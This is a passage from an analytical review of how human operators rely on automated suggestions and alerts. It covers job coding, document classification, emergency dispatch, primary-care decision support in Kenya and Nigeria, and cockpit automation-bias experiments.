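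The median time per description fell from 60.6 seconds to 38.0, and every coder became faster. None of them used the option to have OPERAS file its high-confidence codes automatically. They checked every suggestion, whatever its stated chance of being correct, and changed 34% to 44% of the occupation codes and 45% to 57% of the sector codes. Langezaal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust in an unfamiliar tool and expect coding to speed up as trust grows. Part of the time saved would then come from less checking, so the speed and accuracy measured in a first session may not hold after a year of use.

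To measure agreement, the study used *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Occupation coders usually fall well short of 1. *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding* cites two German comparisons, mostly between professional coding agencies, in which kappa averaged 0.51 and 0.46 for the most detailed codes. The next table shows averages of the values that Langezaal and colleagues report for the most detailed codes in their own study, which used an earlier manual coding of the same descriptions as its reference.

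| | By hand | With OPERAS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occupation: coders with one another | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Occupation: coders with the reference | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Sector: coders with one another | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sector: coders with the reference | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Higher agreement among coders can come from fewer errors or from shared ones. Two coders who are each right in 70% of cases, and whose errors are independent and scattered over many codes, agree in about 49% of cases. If training raised their accuracy to 85%, they would agree in about 72%. They would also agree in about 72% if their accuracy stayed at 70% but both accepted the same program's first suggestion in the same 46% of cases, provided that the program was right 70% of the time.

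Double coding exposes many errors when coders make different mistakes, and in a large survey some of those mistakes cancel out. But if coders accept the same wrong suggestion, double coding misses the error and the totals shift in one direction. Comparing the codes with those that experts assigned without seeing the suggestions can distinguish the two explanations.

The OPERAS results fit a mixture of real improvement and shared reliance on the suggestions. Coders moved closer to the manual reference, which suggests improvement. For occupation, though, they moved about twice as far towards one another as towards the reference, as expected if they sometimes accepted the same doubtful code. For sector, they moved further towards the reference than towards one another. The reference is also a human coding, so these differences are only clues and cannot measure accuracy.

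Langezaal and colleagues do not establish their claim that wrong suggestions had no influence on the coders' final choices. They cite how many suggestions the coders changed, but a coder who corrects a third of the suggestions may still have accepted wrong ones among the rest. They also cite the overall distribution of codes, which was about the same with OPERAS as without it, but that comparison used broad groups of codes and would miss errors within a group or errors that offset one another.

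### The effort of correcting a suggestion

Overriding a suggestion usually takes more work than accepting it, because the operator has to find something better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether greenhouse gas emissions figures, each presented as "according to the AI", were correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control which ones were wrong.

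Each participant judged ten tables. Half of the participants could just mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. Separately, the researchers made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. They scored only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

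Requiring participants to supply the correct figure made them challenge fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the wrong ones (over-reliance), as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but also rejected fewer of the right ones (under-reliance), so the total number of errors stayed about the same. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement, and there was no difference in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

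That balance depends on how often the suggestions are right. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, a far higher error rate than a useful coding aid would have. If 90% of suggestions were right, a reduction in needless overrides would apply to nine times as many cases as the increase in wrong acceptances, and the extra effort might reduce errors overall. It would still do more harm than good where the few wrong suggestions hide the most serious cases, such as a kidnap coded as a concern for welfare.

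A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Scepticism also helped more than it usually would because so many of the suggestions were wrong. With a more accurate machine, needless rejections would offset more of that benefit. The finding is a reason to expect operators to differ, but it is weak evidence for hiring sceptics.

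Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, since the table in front of them showed the right one. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to detect by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One correct suggestion also depended on specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants recognised it as correct. Operators of a coding aid may likewise find it easier to reject a code that contradicts the text than one that matches its words but breaks a coding rule.

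The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can compare ways of asking for corrections but cannot show whether the suggestions themselves raised or lowered accuracy.

### Classified or unclassified

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) had specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, do a version of their normal work, which is deciding whether a document contains classified information by comparing it with an official guide. The two possible errors have very different consequences, since a classified document marked as unclassified may be released.

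In the first experiment, 14 reviewers read 24 excerpts of about ten lines each. Half came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Compared with no suggestion, correct suggestions made reviewers better at telling classified from unclassified text, and wrong ones made them worse. For security reasons, the study reports only relative changes in accuracy. The clearest harm was a 25% drop in accuracy, compared with no suggestion, when a machine-learning program labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and supported the label with a score, a list of key terms and highlighting in the text.

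A second program, based on the rules in the guide, made the same mistake without showing supporting information, and the study found no significant drop in that case. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it came with more information. The result is suggestive, but the two programs differed in other ways, and each reviewer saw only four classified excerpts with a wrong suggestion of any kind.

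When the program labelled an unclassified excerpt "classified", the main effect was that reviewers who reached the right answer took longer, probably because they reread the text for something they might have missed.

In the second experiment, seven reviewers used an interactive version of the guide to review whole documents of up to 113 pages. For classified documents, correct suggestions doubled their accuracy and cut their time by 42%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy was 14% above the baseline, with a confidence interval from 85% below to 113% above. The study describes this as no change, but the data are also consistent with a large drop in accuracy. The suggestions came from a real program, so the documents it got wrong also differed from those it got right, and may have been harder.

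Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. This finding is tentative because it comes from only seven people. If it holds more widely, an office that rechecks only the entries its operators feel unsure about will miss many of its commission errors.

### Entries that nobody suggested

In some registration tasks, the operator must decide how many entries to make as well as which code to give each one. A hospital note can contain dozens of conditions, drugs and procedures, and a program that fills in the common ones should leave the clinician more time for the others. Levy and colleagues tested this in their second stage. For most participants, the program had marked and labelled about three quarters of the terms in a note before they opened it. They could accept each annotation with one click, change it or delete it, and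 they had to add any that were missing.

Participants accepted nearly all of the correct annotations. When the program had marked the right words but given them a wrong label, the median participant accepted it 17% of the time. Individuals ranged from 8% to 58%, and the differences did not reflect skill, since the participant who accepted 58% had scored above average for their group in the first stage. Some wrong labels misled many participants. Ten accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as a mental trait, for a patient with a persistent cough, even though the definition was one click away.

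The pre-filled notes had a larger effect on what participants added themselves. Participants with pre-filled notes marked a median of 58% of the terms that the program had left unmarked, compared with 74% for those who started from a blank note. The blank-note group had only three people, but the changes from participants' own earlier results are consistent with this difference. Between the two stages, the share of such terms that people marked fell by 12 percentage points on average for those who received pre-filled notes and rose by 4 points for those who did not.

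These are omission errors, which leave no record, so a review of the accepted annotations would not find them. The participants were unaware of the change. In the exit survey, everyone who had worked with pre-filled notes said the annotations had made it easier to mark the remaining terms.

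## Alerts raised while the operator is working

A background checker shows only alerts, whereas a coding aid proposes an answer for every case. Operators therefore have less advice to read, and they can get it while the caller is still on the line or the patient is still in the room. But each alert distracts them from the conversation, and operators who see too many pointless alerts may stop reading them, a problem called *alert fatigue*.

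### When the program interrupts

As speech or notes come in, the program repeatedly uses everything said or typed so far to compute the probability that the condition is present. If the probability is above a threshold that the program's designers set in advance, a message appears on the operator's screen. Otherwise, the program waits for more material.

The program checks each call repeatedly, and any check can raise a false alert. If it checks a three-minute call every second, the probability can cross the threshold at any of 180 checks, and a single crossing triggers an alert. Designers therefore need to count false alerts per call rather than per check. They also have to balance reliability against speed. An alert after 20 seconds is based on very few words, while an alert after three minutes may come after the operator has decided.

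The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the condition is present, *B* the benefit of acting on a true alert and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of acting when the condition is present is 19 times the harm of acting when it is absent, the operator should act whenever *p*, the probability that it is present, is above 5%. A sensible threshold for grave conditions can therefore produce mostly false alerts.

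### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The best-known field test of such a checker is a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). A model analysed calls to the 112 emergency number and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. If they recognise an arrest, they can tell the caller how to give chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. If they miss it, the patient can go several minutes without treatment.

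When the probability crossed the threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it. If they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The trial ran for 16 months, from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The service received 226,130 calls, but its servers were too small for the load and the model processed only 169,049 of them. It flagged 5,847 as possible cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible. A random-number program assigned each eligible call to one of two groups. In 2,581 calls the dispatcher saw the alert, and in 2,661 the system hid the alert but recorded its time.

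Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 of these calls, leaving 654. Many of the excluded calls were false alerts, with no confirmed arrest in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. Others were repeat calls about the same incident, requests from the police, or calls in which someone had started resuscitation before phoning.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
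| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). By a standard approximation, the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The model typically crossed its threshold before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, but the time from then until recognition was barely shorter for dispatchers who saw the alert than for those who did not.

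The trial's sample size assumed that alerts would raise recognition by 10 percentage points, based on the gap between the model and dispatchers in earlier work. But dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points.

The model recognised 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among the processed calls, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The dispatchers' figure is lower than in the trial, where they recognised more than 90% of the flagged arrests, because it includes arrests that the model never flagged. They must have done much worse on those, although the trial's exclusions prevent an exact comparison. The model and the dispatchers therefore seem to have missed many of the same calls, which limits how much either could help the other.

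The analysis included only flagged calls with confirmed arrests. This allowed a fair comparison of the alert's effect on those calls, since showing an alert is unlikely to change whether the registry confirms an arrest. But the comparison cannot show whether false alerts led dispatchers to treat other conditions as cardiac arrests (commission errors), or whether dispatchers became less watchful when no alert appeared, which would lead to omission errors in the 15% of arrests that the model missed. The same dispatchers also worked in both groups, so anything they learned from earlier alerts could have improved their handling of the control calls.

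### Ignoring alerts that are usually false

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were for real cardiac arrests, partly because arrests were rare. They made up 1,110 (0.66%) of the 169,049 processed calls. The model's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 of them. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. The positive predictive value is therefore 944 / (944 + 4,366), or 17.8%. These calculated counts total 5,310 alerts, somewhat fewer than the 5,847 flagged calls in the trial's flow chart, and Blomberg and colleagues do not reconcile the two totals.

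The same calculation for the dispatchers shows what the model's extra sensitivity cost:

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrests recognised | 944 | 860 |
| Other calls taken for arrests | 4,366 | 672 |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 56% |

The model found 84 more arrests than the dispatchers but raised about 3,700 more false alarms. Making it more sensitive would barely change its positive predictive value, which would be only 20% even if it caught every arrest at the same specificity. Raising the model's specificity from 97.4% to 99% would increase its positive predictive value to 36%.

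A missed cardiac arrest is far worse than a needless ambulance, so sending help can be worthwhile even though about five alerts in six are false. By the threshold formula, responding at a 17.8% probability of arrest is worthwhile if the benefit of a true response is more than 4.6 times the harm of a false one, as it surely is for cardiac arrest.

However, that calculation counts arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised without the alert. An alert can help only with the others, and in the two groups together dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the flagged arrests. Another 4,283 alerts were false, and in 1,519 of those calls the dispatcher sent less than the full cardiac arrest response. Obeying every alert would therefore have meant about 28 more full responses to false alerts for each additional arrest recognised, so the benefit of recognising an arrest would have to be about 28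 times the harm of an unnecessary response, not 4.6 times.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would have raised the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens by 2.7%. A service with spare ambulances might accept that increase, but one with patients already waiting might not. The dispatcher can also respond to an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, which takes fewer resources than sending an ambulance. Overriding the alert after asking is a judgement, but dismissing it without listening for anything new is under-reliance, even though most such dismissals will turn out to be correct.

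Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. The data only partly support this, because dispatchers missed just 22 arrests after seeing an alert and were right to doubt most of the other alerts. Blomberg and colleagues also call for better specificity, which would give dispatchers more reason to comply.

### Later evidence from emergency dispatch

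Few trials have followed. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that prospective evaluations in dispatch are uncommon and cites one randomised trial of support for recognising cardiac arrest. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies of any kind on recognising an arrest and activating the emergency response.

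A trial of a different task in two Swedish regions had a more encouraging result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a random half of these situations, the screen marked the patient with the highest computed risk. The researchers later judged the dispatcher's choice using a standard score based on the patients' first recorded vital signs.

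Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the worst score in 68.3% of 660 situations with the marking and 62.5% of 585 without it. Random choice would have been correct in 55.7%, because the researchers counted ties as correct. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. The result is fragile because the trial stopped short of its planned size, and Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could change whether the result was significant. The uneven group sizes also suggest that some dispatchers repeated the request when the marking did not appear.

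Still, dispatchers who could see the marking followed it 80.9% of the time. In the control group, who could not see it, dispatchers' choices matched the model's in only 54.0% of situations. The marking changed what dispatchers did, whereas the Copenhagen alert had little visible effect.

The Swedish task avoids the base-rate problem. One of the waiting patients has to come first, so the model does not need to find a rare condition among thousands of ordinary calls. The advice also does not interrupt the dispatcher, who has already stopped to ask for a comparison. The model's success in this task is therefore weak evidence of whether dispatchers would heed a warning they had not asked for.

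For strokes, the evidence still comes from recorded calls. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on Copenhagen calls from 2021. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the model identified 63.0% of strokes and the call handlers 52.7%, with positive predictive values of 24.9% and 17.1% respectively. No call handler saw the model's output, so the comparison cannot show how it would affect their decisions.

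The base rate can also be hard to see in retrospective figures. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combined call transcripts with medical records in Bergen, Norway, and reached a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. Strokes made up 23% of the sample (684 of 2,980 calls), so slightly more than half of the calls the model flagged were strokes.

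Results in live use would be very different. Bergen's emergency centre handles about 56,000 calls a year, and the study counted 831 stroke patients whom it was the first to assess over two years, which suggests that about 0.7% of calls are for strokes. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 3% of its alerts would be for strokes. Iversen and colleagues describe their evaluation as exploratory and have not yet tuned the threshold. The model identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, which is a reason to continue, but the sample is far too small to estimate the model's value as a second opinion.

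### From a button to a background check

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, wanted to catch common errors, but its clinicians often did not ask for help. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat everything from coughs to chronic disease, often without a specialist to consult.

In February 2024 Penda Health introduced AI Consult, which sent a clinician's notes to a language model when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's staff audited 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and found none unsafe. However, it also reports that clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, and that many did not act on correct advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health*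 (2025) attributes the limited use to clinicians having to request help and interrupt their conversation with the patient.

Penda replaced the button with a background check in January 2025. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves on to another, the system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a proposed action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

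In an example from OpenAI, a blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician had recorded only bacterial tonsillitis. After an alert that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described another case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, until a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

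Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and was reluctant to take them back. Running it too early produced alerts about notes the clinician had not yet had time to write. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, so clinicians could be caught in a cycle of pop-ups about unfinished notes.

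Penda adjusted the alert thresholds to reduce alert fatigue. The first version raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, which clinicians need for almost any diagnosis. It also removed requests that didn't fit local practice, such as those for blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. The green tick kept clinicians from pausing to see whether an alert was coming.

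These changes did not make clinicians act on the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with access left a red alert unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of visits, which Penda called the "left in red" rate. The rate was similar among clinicians without access, for whom the program ran invisibly. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach clinicians, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate among clinicians with access fell to 20%, while the rate among the others stayed at about 40%.

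Not all clinicians improved. Those who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged. In the survey, some clinicians still complained of too many prompts and of advice that kept changing.

The number of alerts was probably not the problem in Copenhagen, since the model flagged about 3.5% of calls and the trial hid half of those alerts. At Penda, the first check in at least one category was red in 45% of visits at the start. Staff at the two services had different reasons to ignore alerts, because Copenhagen's were rare but usually wrong, while Penda's were frequent but usually gave reasonable advice. Operators can also ignore correct scores because they distrust them, as later evidence from other services shows.

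A clinician can clear a red alert without correcting an error. One with a low "left in red" rate may have treated patients better, or may have changed the notes until the alerts cleared. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose final diagnosis check was red, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. The colours were informative, but a clinician who stopped thinking about the diagnosis once the check turned green would have missed the errors in that last group.

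### Better notes, similar outcomes

Korom and colleagues measured the effect during a rollout in which Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the background check. They report 39,849 visits, although their group totals add up to 39,579. A group of 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

In the main period, after coaching began, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of clinicians with access to the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and not statistically significant. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

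Patients did not report a clear difference. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with access said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

The study relied on what clinicians wrote. A checker that prompts clinicians for missing details will lengthen their notes, and clinicians with access did write more. A reviewer may then mistake better documentation for better care. Care is also hard to judge from a note. Physicians who reviewed the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29.

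The estimated reductions in treatment errors were larger when two language models reviewed the records (19% and 22%) than when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had already been revising their notes in response to a language model. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician reviewers, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

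That evidence came from a 2026 trial led by researchers in Kenya and Britain. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work either with the tool or without it throughout. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a *treatment failure*, such as symptoms that brought them back, an unplanned transfer to more advanced care, or a harmful prescribing error.

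Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of those in the comparison group. If treatment failed more often at clinics like this one, regardless of who saw the patient, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

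The adjusted odds of treatment failure were 23% lower, which NPR describes less precisely as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. The raw share of failures was slightly higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

The notes clearly improved. In 2,000 visits rated by the expert panel, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the trial found no significant improvement in specific decisions, such as correct antibiotic use for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real effect.

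The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Because clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed some or all of it. Partial compliance was therefore a large part of the problem, and a count of accepted and ignored alerts would not have shown this.

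One reason records might improve more than outcomes is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician writes or prescribes, so few errors turn into treatment failures. Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and one error in 50 would have caused a treatment failure. The failure rate would then fall from 20 per 1,000 to about 18.6. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need more than 140,000 patients in each group, even without allowing for differences between clinicians.

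Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. But a larger trial would settle only whether there is a small benefit, and it could confirm that there is none. The better notes do not prove that patients' health improved and the trial failed to detect it.

Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of the care they received. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients with appropriate prescriptions. Some patients may have been satisfied just because they got medicine. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic could therefore improve the treatment but leave the patient less satisfied.

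### Doctors who examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes reflected better decisions by having a second clinician examine each patient. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker saw a patient, drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. Unlike Penda's alerts, the comments came after an initial answer, but the same question arises of how to judge the result.

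An on-site physician then examined and treated the patient independently. Later, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one. The study included 660 patients, but the results for the physicians' ratings used only 491 visits because a software error had kept the plans in the same order in the earlier ones.

The health workers said that the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The advice reduced the share of plans with missing medication by 2.5 percentage points and the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points. It had no measurable effect on errors in diagnosis, and it increased the number of tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be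 useful.

For 59 patients, academic physicians also reviewed the plans from the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The on-site physicians found a drop of less than 4 points for the same patients, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians placed more value on the extra care the model recommended.

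The academic physicians were not necessarily misled by the notes. They had more training and may have given more weight to future risks. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known that a treatment was unsuitable or unlikely to work. Either way, the result shows that the same advice can look helpful to someone reading the record and nearly useless to someone who examined the patient.

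As a check that did not depend on either group's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom nobody had planned to test. After reading the advice, the health workers added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. They removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model's advice was to confirm malaria before treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

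The health workers were also poor at separating useful advice from the rest. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another language model sorted the recommendations, but a difference this small means that the workers' review did very little to filter out unhelpful advice while keeping the helpful advice.

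Some of that advice may have been poor because the health workers had recorded too little. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the workers' descriptions of symptoms and examination findings with the physicians' and ran the model again. Its recommendations on laboratory tests moved closer to the physicians' decisions, but those on prescriptions hardly changed. The model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

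## Why operators accept wrong suggestions

The health workers in Kano had no sure way to tell helpful from unhelpful advice. But in the 1990s, psychologists using a simulated cockpit found that people also accept wrong advice when the right answer is on the screen in front of them.

### The simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students, one at a time, on a computer program that imitated part of a pilot's work. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. The student also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into the red. The eight flights lasted just over eight minutes each and included 100 events in all.

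Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It worked correctly for 88 events. For six it gave no message, and for another six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows the averages from Skitka's final report to NASA.

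| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpit design.

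The aid still increased the total number of correct responses. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group on ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events (12%) where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about 20% of events.

The scoring makes the unaided students look more watchful than they were. Skitka counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, but counted only the right press as a correct response to an ordinary event. That may be why the unaided group noticed 97% of the unannounced events but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary ones. The same rule applied to both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups.

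On average, the students underestimated the aid, which detected 94% of events and gave correct instructions 94% of the time. They put both figures at about 82%, yet they followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew were better.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why operators accept wrong suggestions. All four can operate at once, but each implies that different conditions will make the problem worse.

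| Explanation | Why the operator accepts wrong advice | When acceptance should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Checking costs more than it seems to be worth | Checks take longer, or mistakes matter less |
| Presumed authority | The machine seems to know better | The advice comes from a machine instead of a person |
| Fading attention | A run of correct advice teaches the operator to stop looking | The machine has worked for longer without failing |
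| Shared responsibility | The machine seems to be answerable too | Someone or something else is also watching |

The effort explanation is the easiest to make exact. Let *q* be the probability that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would reveal the error, *L* the cost of a wrong entry and *k* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile only if

*q d L* > *k*

If 6% of suggestions are wrong and a check catches 90% of the errors, checking is worthwhile only when *L*, the loss from a wrong entry, is at least 18.5 times *k*, the effort of a check. If only 1% are wrong, *L* must be at least 111 times *k*. An operator who checks a more accurate machine less often may therefore be making a sensible choice. But the operator puts in the time and attention, while much of *L* usually falls on somebody else, such as the person whose call is put in the wrong category.

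The cockpit students' answers to a questionnaire fit two of the other explanations. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Believing that the aid made them more accurate had similar correlations with errors. However, the students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Students who thought wrong instructions from the aid were more common made fewer errors of both kinds, although Skitka's summary describes the opposite relationship.

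Skitka's group then tested whether a second person would help. All the students used the aid, but 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with the co-pilots also given 75 multiplication problems to solve. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. If two partners had each missed 1.85 events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times. The result fits the idea that people do less when they share a duty, but it would be the same if both partners stopped looking whenever the aid gave no alert.

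Reminders to verify each instruction made no significant difference in that experiment, whether in training or on the screen. Students whose training described omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, versus 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events. Apparently, people can learn to doubt a message more easily than to check for events that no message announces.

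In a 1998 study of professional pilots in a simulator, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have differed from the others in other ways, so the finding does not show that an employer could create the same effect. Similarly, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring task in which telling people they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

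The evidence that people defer more to machines than to human advisers is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. This agrees with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies in public administration. Operators may still defer too readily to advice, but in these studies they did not do so because it came from a computer.

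### Checking without noticing

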